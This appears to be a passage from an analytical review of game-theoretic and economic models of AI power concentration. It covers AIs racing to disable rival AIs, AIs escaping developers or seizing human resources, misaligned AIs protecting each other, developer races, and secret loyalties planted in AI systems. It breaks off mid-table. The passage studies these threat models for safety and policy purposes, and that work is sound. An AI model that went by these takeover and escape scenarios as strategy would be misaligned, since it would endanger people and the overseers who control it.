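
Even below that level, competition rewards AIs for paying people what their help is worth, not for caring about them. An AI that pays people more than that still grows more slowly than its rivals. People could therefore do well under competing AIs for decades without learning much about how those AIs would treat them once human help was no longer useful.

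A single AI with no rivals avoids this competitive pressure, although its copies and successors could still differ and compete. If there are many AIs, people need an authority that can penalise any of them. Hendrycks suggests that unprecedented global coordination could prevent natural selection among AIs, and Boudry and Friederich want people to keep control of how AIs reproduce. Either plan could fail if one country let its AIs copy themselves freely, so having many AIs may be safe only if enforcement is centralised.

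An AI Leviathan could provide that enforcement, but its members would also be AIs. If misaligned members protected each other, the Leviathan would have its own tipping point. With the numbers used earlier, it would stop working once misaligned AIs held more than half of all AI resources.

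## Will power end up with one AI or with several?

Whether one AI dominates or several compete may depend on what the first very capable AI does before the next one is ready. If the first can disable each later AI before that one can protect itself, it will have no rivals.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this idea into the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Two AIs want power, and one starts before the other. Each goes through a "takeoff", which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers an opponent that has not finished its defence, and always fails against one that has.

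Four lengths of time affect whether power ends up with one AI or several. The takeoff time, TT, is how long takeoff lasts. The lag, LT, is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. The attack time, AT, and the defence time, DT, are how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the first AI can attack after TT + AT, and the second completes its defence after LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore prevails alone if

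TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days, the second AI lags the first by 15 days, and a defence takes 3 days. The first AI finishes its attack 8 days before the second could complete its defence, so the first wins. If the attack takes 30 days, the second AI completes its defence with 12 days to spare and both survive.

The length of takeoff makes no difference, whether it is a week or ten years, as long as it is the same for both AIs. The second AI would survive even the 10-day attack if its takeoff were 10 days shorter, perhaps because its developers had learned from the first one.

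Bostrom argued that the course of takeoff matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where most of its improvement comes from its own work, and three more to become superintelligent. With a six-month lead, the first AI becomes superintelligent three months before the second reaches that point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree only because, in their model, a finished defence works however strong the attacker is.

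They accept that takeoff would matter again if a stronger attacker had a better chance of success. One option they mention is to set an AI's chance of winning equal to its share of the two sides' combined strength. If AIs double in strength every year, a six-month lead makes the first AI about 1.4 times as strong as the second and gives it a 59 per cent chance of winning. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as strong and gives it a 98 per cent chance.

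### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about these times into probabilities. One method represents each time with a normal distribution (a bell curve). They give two examples, which we can read as days. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI prevails alone |
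|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Close to 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

In the top row, the second AI needs 63 days on average to catch up and defend itself, while the first can attack after 6. In the bottom row, the second AI needs only 18 days and the attack takes 30.

These probabilities are extreme because the examples assume somebody can guess the times to within a few days. If the uncertainties about the lag and the attack time in the bottom row were each 10 days instead of 3, the chance that the first AI prevails alone would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent.

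The other method requires only a guess about which of the three times is longest and which is shortest. Suppose somebody expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign these probabilities:

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | The first AI only |
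| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | The first AI only |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | The first AI only |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | The first AI only |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first AI prevails alone whenever the attack time is shorter than at least one of the lag and the defence time. The top four rows cover these cases and add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first AI can also win when the attack takes longer than both. For example, if an attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and a defence takes 5, the defence is ready on day 11, a day after the attack.

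Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the three rows in which the lag is longer than the attack time, and the guessed probabilities of those rows add up to 0.91. Anyone who expected attacks to take years would get a much lower figure from the same model.

### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that an attack would probably take less time than a defence. They rely on cybersecurity research, where an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. This advantage may disappear when both sides invest heavily, because the defender can eventually find and repair almost every flaw.

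Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a 50 per cent chance of finding any given one. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one that the defender missed. If they each have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker's chance of finding one that the defender missed falls to about 10 per cent. AIs that were extremely good at finding flaws might therefore make computer systems safer, provided the defender had time to repair the flaws before an attack.

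This evidence covers only cyberattacks. An AI might also destroy data centres or cut off their electricity, and a defender can't protect a power station from physical attack by repairing its software.

### How far behind is the second AI?

The lag should be shorter when many developers are working on advanced AI, because their systems fill in the gaps between levels of capability. It could be longer if capability rises in unpredictable jumps.

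AI developers currently follow one another closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into an index. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-4 had led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for as long as 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

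These figures count models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

Some groups of developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap rises to six months on a stricter test, which requires an open model's estimated score to exceed that of the closed model. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

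The order can also change quickly. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put the top three models, from three companies, within three points on another index. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came third.

Epoch AI's gaps are between public releases, whereas the lag in the model runs from the start of one AI's takeoff to the start of another's. A developer may use a system privately for months before releasing it. If one company finished a system in January and released it in June, and a rival finished an equally good one in May and released it in July, the releases would be one month apart even though the systems were finished four months apart. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

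In their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an AI "released" when it is pursuing its goals autonomously, which could happen by accident or through the AI's own efforts. A company can sell an AI to millions of customers without releasing it in this sense, and an AI could escape from a company that had never sold it.

Past gaps between leading AIs may also be a poor guide to the gap at the necessary level of capability. If developers reach that level through a sudden jump, the first AI to get there could be years ahead of the next, even if its predecessors were only weeks ahead of their closest rivals.

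Even if these gaps equalled the lag, answering the question would still require an estimate of the attack time. The next table assumes, for illustration, that a defence takes 30 days.

| Gap used as the lag | Lag in days | The first AI prevails alone if an attack takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Median time that a model leads the index | 49 | 79 days |
| Open models behind closed ones | 120 | 150 days |
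| Chinese models behind American ones | 210 | 240 days |

A seven-week lag would be more than enough time for an AI that could disable its rivals over a weekend, but far too little for one that first had to build factories and an army of robots.

### Would the first AI choose to attack?

The simplest version of the model has the first AI attack as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it decide whether attacking is worthwhile. Let V be the value of victory to the AI, F the value of a failed attack, and N the value of not attacking. With a chance p of victory, it attacks if

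pV + (1 − p)F > N, which means p > (N − F)/(V − F).

The next table illustrates this with V set at 100.

| Situation | N | F | Chance of victory the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed attack costs little | 60 | 50 | 20% |
| A failed attack brings heavy retaliation | 60 | −300 | 90% |
| The AI gets nearly all it wants without attacking | 98 | 50 | 96% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to an AI than leaving its rival alone, because the rival could get in its way or one day overtake it and attack. They therefore predict that the first AI will nearly always attack unless a failed attack would harm it severely. Other AIs could increase that harm by refusing to trade with the attacker. Developers could also build AIs with limited goals, which would have less to gain from victory.

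The second AI can also attack, but it starts later. If the first AI is defending itself, the attack succeeds only if the defence takes longer than the lag and the attack combined (LT + AT < DT). The second AI also risks being disabled while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect it to defend itself in most cases.

An AI might not know whether it is first or second. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this would make it more cautious, because it would be less confident of winning and more worried about an attack. They recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and their own position.

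This recommendation seems to contradict Fearon, who argues that private information about strength is a cause of war. But the opponents in Fearon's model can bargain, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs won't make deals at all. If AIs can bargain, keeping them uncertain could make war between them more likely.

Uncertainty may also fail to restrain an AI if defences are too slow. Suppose two AIs know that one is 180 days ahead of the other, but not which one. An attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If an AI is behind and its rival attacks, it will be disabled whatever it does. If it is ahead, it will win by attacking. An AI that expects its rival to attack therefore does best to attack as well. In this example, uncertainty prevents an attack only if each AI expects the other to hold back and a failed attack would leave the attacker much worse off.

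The more AIs there are, the harder it is for one to defeat all the others. An attacker must defeat every rival before any of them completes a defence, and must divide its resources between the attacks. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance against each of 19 rivals, it would have only about a 14 per cent chance of defeating them all. But these chances might not be independent. If all 19 ran on similar software, one flaw could disable them all.

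For power to end up with several AIs, a multipolar world would also have to last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a single round and think it reasonable to assume that the first encounter between two AIs will decide the outcome. But if there were a 5 per cent chance each year that some AI would discover and use an attack that beat all existing defences, a world with several AIs would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. A single AI that had already won would not face this risk unless new rivals appeared or its own successors turned against it.

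### When gaining power means losing control

Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* models a jungle economy, where the strong take whatever they like from the weak. The model has no defences, and weaker parties cannot band together. If an AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, the only equilibrium is one where it takes everything.

Gans then extends his model to examine how an AI would become that strong. The AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. As its power grows, it can take from stronger and stronger people, and it continues as long as the next group owns more than the AI would have to spend to overpower them.

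Suppose people own 100 units of resources in equal shares, and overpowering the weakest fraction y of them uses up 40y² units. Overpowering everybody uses up 40, so the AI takes everything and is left with 60. If overpowering people uses up twice as much, 80y², taking everything would leave the AI only 20. It keeps the most, about 31, by overpowering only the weakest 62 per cent or so. The strongest 38 per cent keep their resources, because overpowering them too would use up more than the AI would gain.

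Gans's main argument is that an AI might not try to gain power even if it could. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires creating one that specialises in it. Once this new AI was stronger than its creator, it would take its creator's resources as well. An AI that wanted paperclips would end up with none, so it would never create an AI that specialises in gaining power.

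The original AI could still create AIs that specialise in research, since these would not gain power over it. The research AIs would have no reason to create a power-seeking AI either, because they would also lose their resources to it. The original AI would therefore remain weak and get what it needed by trading. Gans concludes that its existence could not make humans worse off. But even an AI that only traded could outbid humans for land and energy.

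The restraint depends on the AI being almost sure to lose control. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips by trading, 1,000 by creating a power-seeking AI that obeys it, and none if the new AI disobeys. It will create the new AI if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of obedience. If success were worth 10,000 paperclips, a chance above 1 per cent would be enough. An AI with an insatiable goal might therefore accept a very low chance of success.

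Gans's model also has only one paperclip AI. If a rival were about to take over, an AI that held back might expect to make only 20 paperclips instead of 100, so a 2 per cent chance of controlling its creation would be enough to justify the original gamble. Human developers already face a similar choice, and they keep building more capable systems partly because a competitor might build them first.

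Gans considers two ways an AI could gain power without losing control. First, it might be better than humans at specifying the goals of an AI it creates. He doubts this would be enough, because the new AI could never be certain its job was finished, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. Second, the original AI might improve itself directly without changing its goals, so it would not have to trust another AI. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and that his result depends on the answer.

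To set a hard test for his own optimistic argument, Thompson assumes that his AI is strong enough to control its helpers. He doesn't try to show that such control is possible. Strength may not be enough, because the helper in Gans's model is built to become stronger than its creator. To stay in control, the creator would have to give the helper the right goals, or use it to design weapons and then keep those weapons for itself.

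Gans's argument doesn't show that power will remain divided either. If an AI wrongly believes that it can control an AI it creates, the new AI could take over, leaving a single dominant AI.

### Pressure towards a single AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect power to become more centralised even if nobody plans it. ("p(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Like Hendrycks, they expect competition to push companies to hand their decisions to AI, because a company that had humans approve everything would lose customers to faster rivals.

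This explains why humans might lose control over decisions, but not why a single AI would gain it, since a million companies could hand their decisions to a million different AIs. Growiec and Prettner's case for centralisation depends on two further features of software. First, anyone who has an AI's code can copy it perfectly at almost no cost and run the copies on all the available hardware, whereas a talented person has only one brain. Second, they expect small differences between AIs to grow as the better ones gain more computing power and improve themselves, so that one may eventually dominate the rest.

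Whether small differences in capability grow depends on how the AIs improve. Suppose the leading AI has a capability of 100 and its rival has 90. The table shows the rival's capability when the leader reaches 10,000.

| How both AIs improve | Rival's capability |
|---|---|
| By the same fixed amount each month | 9,990 |
| By the same percentage each month | 9,000 |
| By a percentage that rises in proportion to capability | About 826 |

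The rival starts 10 per cent behind in every case. It almost catches up in the top row, stays 10 per cent behind in the middle row, and falls behind by a factor of 12 in the bottom row. Growiec and Prettner's prediction requires either that the gap widen much as it does in the bottom row, or that the leader be able to keep computing power from its rivals.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers several powerful AIs more likely than one. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that physical limits slow the expansion of hardware, and that leading developers are only slightly ahead of their competitors. Epoch AI's data show that the leader changes often, which supports the last point for current models, but they can't show how a much more capable AI would improve itself.

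Easy copying can also help rivals. If somebody steals or publishes the weights of the best model, anyone with enough hardware can run it too. Copying favours a single AI only if that AI can keep its code secret and gain control of most of the hardware, which now belongs to many companies and governments.

Growiec and Prettner expect humans to lose power and resources even if there is a lasting balance between several AIs. They also expect any AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones.

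### What would decide the outcome

These predictions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly an AI could attack, how easily others could defend themselves, and whether an AI could control more powerful successors. These factors affect one another. For example, if an AI needs a stronger successor to defeat its rivals, the time it spends making sure it can control that successor adds to the time its attack takes.

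Suppose the lag is 49 days and a defence takes 30, so the first AI has to attack within 79 days. It could build a successor and attack in 20 days, but it would need another 200 to be confident of controlling the successor. If it waits until it is confident, its rival will have time to complete a defence, and both will survive. Attacking sooner would win the race for its side, but the successor may then take over from it. The first AI's caution could therefore keep power divided, unless the second AI is reckless enough to use the extra time to attack.

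People could also affect the outcome by building defences before any of these AIs exist, because those defences would not be subject to the lag. A defence that the second AI has to build itself will come too late if the lag is longer than the attack time, even if it takes only an hour to build. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest developing automated systems that find and repair software flaws. These would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower humans, so they would be useful whether power ended up with one AI or several.

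## Is it safer if few or many people control the AI?

Developers may race each other long before AIs can race to attack or defend. This rivalry could tempt them to neglect safety, which is a reason to want fewer developers. But if only a few people control a powerful AI, everyone else depends on how those few behave.

### Racing by cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

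A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which lowers its payoff by ε/n on average. In equilibrium the two effects are equal:

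se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team could overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. It would get about s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

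The next table applies these formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to each other. It is also more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

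However, adding teams can make disaster less likely if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But in the column where no team knows any team's capability, five teams could remove the risk as well as merging would by reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4. Enmity depends partly on what each team expects the winner to do with the AI, so a believable promise to share the benefits could make the race safer without reducing the number of teams.

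The model assumes that safety always slows a team down and that every team races, so no team can decide that the whole project is too dangerous. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) criticise it for leaving out the incentives behind the decision to invest, and they model that decision for two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### Would two countries hold back?

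In this model, from the American research organisation RAND, each country develops AGI either carefully or fast. One country is certain to get there first and gets A, while the other gets B. If only one goes fast, the careful one has a chance x, less than a half, of being first. If either goes fast, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI or starting a war.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.2 and c is 10. Country 1's payoff comes first.

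| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **Country 1 goes fast** | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries go fast and end up with 60 instead of 70. If c is 30, a country that goes fast alone gets only 58, so it prefers to be careful as long as the other is too. In general, the dilemma exists only if

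(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In this example the left side is 18. When c is greater than 18, mutual care is an equilibrium, but so is a race, because a country whose rival goes fast still does better by going fast too.

That last result depends on the questionable assumption that two fast countries do no more harm than one. Suppose instead that one fast country lowers everybody's payoff by 30 and two lower it by 50. A country facing a fast rival would then get 22 by being careful and 20 by going fast, so both would be careful without any treaty. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

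In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Mutual care is easier to sustain if it brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. A deal could therefore weaken as AGI came closer, because each country would have fewer rounds of ordinary benefits to lose by breaking it.

Such a deal requires each country to check that the other is taking precautions, whereas the finding that information makes races more dangerous concerns information about how capable a rival's AI is. Inspectors could confirm the precautions without revealing the AI's capability, although in practice it may be hard to learn one without the other.

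*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, explicitly models the risk of losing control. It assumes that the first side to build superintelligence dominates the other, unless it loses control and everyone suffers a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe −9, the race is a stag hunt when the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent, because a side that can count on its rival to pause will then pause too.

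The 10 per cent threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the amount of trust each side needs in order to pause does. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. If losing the race is worth −1, a side should pause if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing the race is worth −5, it has to be about 71 per cent sure. Fear that the other side will win can therefore start a race that neither side would want if it trusted the other.

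The threshold also depends on whose payoffs count. A commenter on the post points out that, for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought winning was as good as a catastrophe was bad would race at any risk below 50 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, such a leader would race even if the public, with the original payoffs, would rather pause. So when few people make the decision, it matters more whether they have unusual stakes in the outcome.

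Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. They add that the race could undermine liberal democracy, a danger the two-country models leave out. Those models give the United States a single payoff, so they can't represent an outcome in which the country wins but most of its citizens lose their say over how it is run.

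### Sabotage as an outcome and as a threat

Countries can also slow a rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but in the one-round game each does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse. The two might cooperate to stop the technology from spreading under some conditions, but only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

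Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would disable the project. Because states would know this, none would try.

The two accounts differ over what triggers the sabotage. In Root's one-round game, holding back doesn't protect a country, because its rival sabotages it anyway. Deterrence works only if countries that hold back are left alone and the threat of sabotage is credible. A critic's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible.

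If deterrence did work, no single state could rush ahead, but the few governments able to sabotage each other would still decide how AI developed. Everyone else would be protected from a race but would have no control over the AI.

### One project or several?

A government could reduce the number of competitors by merging its companies' work into one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought concludes that the overall effect of this is very unclear, but guesses that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

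The case for merging Western AI projects is that the companies would no longer race each other, and one large project could afford better security. Pooling their computing power might also give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American one. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

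The table for five teams and two teams shows how merging projects could increase the risk. If there are five moderately hostile projects (e = 0.5) and nobody knows how capable any of them is, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If they merge into two national projects and nothing else changes, it falls to zero. But if the merger also raises enmity to 1 and leads each side to spy on the other until both know how capable each is, it rises to 42 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the risk depends on how a merger changes competition as well as on the number of teams.

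Forethought also argues that competition can improve safety. Rivals have a reason to expose faults in each other's systems, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can recognise one. Regulation could prevent some of the worst racing without a merger.

The main danger it describes is what a single project could do with its power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives other people access to them. A project without rivals could keep its best systems to itself. The government could require it to let many firms adapt and sell its models, or limit its right to lobby and buy media companies. But these limits would depend on policy, and a powerful enough project could ignore them.

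Forethought's *AGI and World Government* goes further and suggests that the first successful project could gradually become a world government in practice if AI then improved quickly enough, even if the project began as one of many. In the race model, five teams compete but only one AI wins, so having many developers at the start doesn't guarantee that many people will share control at the end. Whether they do depends partly on how far apart the leading AIs are.

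Governments could also build AGI together, an idea that Forethought examines in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A single project that answered to a hundred governments would give more people a say than five projects that all answered to one president.

### Who holds what the AI needs?

After people have built a powerful AI, the leverage that keeps them well off comes partly from supplying something the AI can't easily replace. Mohseni proves that this leverage disappears if separate groups compete to supply the same thing.

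Suppose three identical groups of people can each provide all the electricity an AI needs. Each group's welfare was 100 before AI and will be 40 if it makes no deal. One group offers to supply the AI on terms that would leave the group with 90. Another can offer to accept 89, since that is much better than 40. The offers fall until the winner gets 40, the same as the losers. This happens even if the AI would lose everything without electricity.

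If the groups' disagreement points differ, the winner may get slightly more. If they are 40, 50 and 60, for example, the group at 40 can win by asking for just under 50, which is still far below the baseline. A seller gets the full value of its input from the AI only if nobody else can offer that input for less.

The theorem assumes that any one group can supply everything the AI needs. If the AI needed 100 units of electricity and each of the three groups could produce only 40, it would have to buy from all of them, and no group would need to accept a payoff of 40 to make a sale. A shortage can therefore give people some leverage even if they don't organise.

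Groups that compete repeatedly might also agree not to undercut each other. As with colluding AIs, such an agreement is harder to keep when more groups are involved, and with millions of independent suppliers it would almost certainly fail unless somebody enforced it.

People are therefore in a stronger position against the AI if they sell together. Mohseni applies this to proposals to govern AI through its chips and data centres. Whoever controls these could have leverage over an AI, but the AI would have no reason to pay anyone else.

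In a computed example of how unequal the results could be, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Everyone else has less bargaining power. If talks failed, they would lose 80 per cent of their pre-AI welfare, while the elite would lose 20 per cent. The table shows how much the AI must care about people (α) to keep each group above the baseline, at two levels of the AI's independence from people (θ).

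| AI's independence (θ) | α needed by the elite | α needed by everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The elite stays above the baseline even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until θ passes about 0.92. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about them a great deal at much lower values of θ.

This example is weaker evidence than the theorem. Mohseni notes that the gap comes from its assumptions about bargaining power and losses. If everyone else had the same bargaining power as the elite and would lose as little from a breakdown, they would need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5 either. The theorem gives a reason for the assumption about bargaining power, since people whom the AI can easily replace have little of it, but it doesn't show that the gap would be as large as in the example.

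A government that watched only average income could wrongly conclude that people were doing well. If 5 per cent of people had 15 times their old income and the other 95 per cent had half of theirs, the average would be more than 20 per cent higher than before AI.

### When those in charge no longer need everyone else

The elite in this example could share its gains, but in the model it has no reason to. Mohseni calls this the alignment question "asked of people". Governments and employers have often had practical reasons to treat people tolerably well, because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does that work, those reasons weaken, even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

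Mohseni recounts a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", in which Jan Kulveit and coauthors argued that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. They think automation could remove that reliance without anybody planning to harm people. Drago and Laine call a similar danger the "intelligence curse" in an essay series. Mohseni compares it to a pattern found in research on oil, where states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes.

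Suppose a government gets 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes on workers. A policy that cuts their output by a fifth costs it 18 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies instead provide 90 per cent of the revenue and workers 10 per cent, the same policy costs it only 2 per cent. A government that responds to its budget could therefore neglect its citizens without becoming any crueller.

This is Olson's argument about encompassing interests, applied to people who own AIs. It also makes McGuire and Olson's result, that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat, less reassuring. If AIs produce nearly everything and the majority owns them, the majority could lose very little by taxing everyone else heavily.

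The people who control the AI could also seize power suddenly. Forethought argues that a single AGI project would make a coup in the United States easier. The project could more easily keep the most advanced systems for itself, and it would be closely tied to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Its developers could also give the AI a secret loyalty to a particular person or group, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover this.

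If five companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering such a loyalty in a rival's system, the chance that at least one would discover it would be about 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if only one company could look. The advantage would be smaller if the companies used the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same things.

The arguments about gradual disempowerment, the intelligence curse and coups are informal. They describe how a few people could stop depending on everyone else, but don't prove when this would happen. Mohseni's chokepoint result is a theorem about competing suppliers, and it doesn't cover whether the people who control a scarce input would be generous. There is some historical evidence that accountability weakens when rulers don't need their subjects' money. But oil states still need some workers and soldiers, so we can't tell from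 them how a government would behave if it needed neither.

### Would open access prevent a superhuman AI?

Giving everyone access to the AI would seem to avoid dependence on a small group. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers a theorem in favour of this. It states that no superhuman AGI can exist if three conditions hold:

- A person can read and copy the AI's code and so knows its strategy.
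- That person always makes the best response to it.
- The AI cannot copy the person's brain to predict what they will do.

A "superhuman" AI must beat this person in at least one game and never lose to them in any. Human experts must also never judge its play to be below average. The method of proof is to look for one game in which the AI fails.

That game is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total payoff grows each time they continue. Suppose it lasts up to ten rounds. A player who stops in round k gets k + 1 and the other gets k − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10. Each player wants to stop just before the other does. Working backwards from the last round shows that the first player should stop immediately, leaving the first player with 2 and the second with 0.

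In experiments, people usually continue for several rounds and earn more than they would by stopping at once. An AI that stopped at once would therefore earn less than average. But if it planned to stop in round 8, a person who had read its code would stop in round 7 and get 8, leaving the AI with 6. Ismail concludes that the AI must either play badly or lose, so it can't be superhuman.

The last step doesn't always work, at least with the payoffs in this illustration, because the AI could choose at random. Suppose the AI moves second and has a 60 per cent chance of stopping in round 8, and otherwise never stops. The person could stop in round 7 and get 8, or continue to the end and get 7 with a 60 per cent chance and 12 with a 40 per cent chance, an average of 9. A rational person therefore continues. But the AI then gets an average of 9.4, so the person finishes behind on average despite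 maximising their own payoff.

Even a flawless proof would give little protection, because the definition of "superhuman" is so strict. An AI that could win any war would not count as superhuman if it lost the centipede game by 8 to 6, but that loss would not make it safe.

The condition that people know the AI's strategy also requires much more than publishing its code. To predict a very large AI, a person might need to run a copy on equally powerful hardware, which few people own, and then work out the best response. The theorem assumes people can do this against any AI in any game, which would already take extraordinary abilities. An AI might also predict people well from records of their past behaviour, without access to anybody's brain. Ismail accepts that the theorem does not hold if any of its three conditions is unmet.

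Open access also lets more people misuse the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AIs skilled at hacking and virology spread widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people each have an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it to do so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent a year. If only ten people had such an AI, and each was a thousand times more likely to misuse it, the chance would be about 1 per cent a year.

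If a million people also used their AIs to detect viruses and repair software, most attacks might fail. The case for wide access is therefore stronger for abilities that help defenders at least as much as attackers.

### Safety from the AI and safety from its controllers

Concentrating control can slow a race and strengthen people's position against the AI, but it leaves everyone else dependent on whoever has it. How much people would have to trust a single project therefore depends partly on how much danger a race adds.

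Suppose a single project would face no pressure to cut corners, and there is a 70 per cent chance that its controllers would treat everyone else well. Suppose also that if five rival projects avoided a disaster and several of them survived, they would keep each other in check well enough to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The next table uses the chances of disaster from the race model with five teams that don't know anybody's capability.

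| Arrangement | Chance of avoiding a disaster | Chance of good treatment afterwards | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
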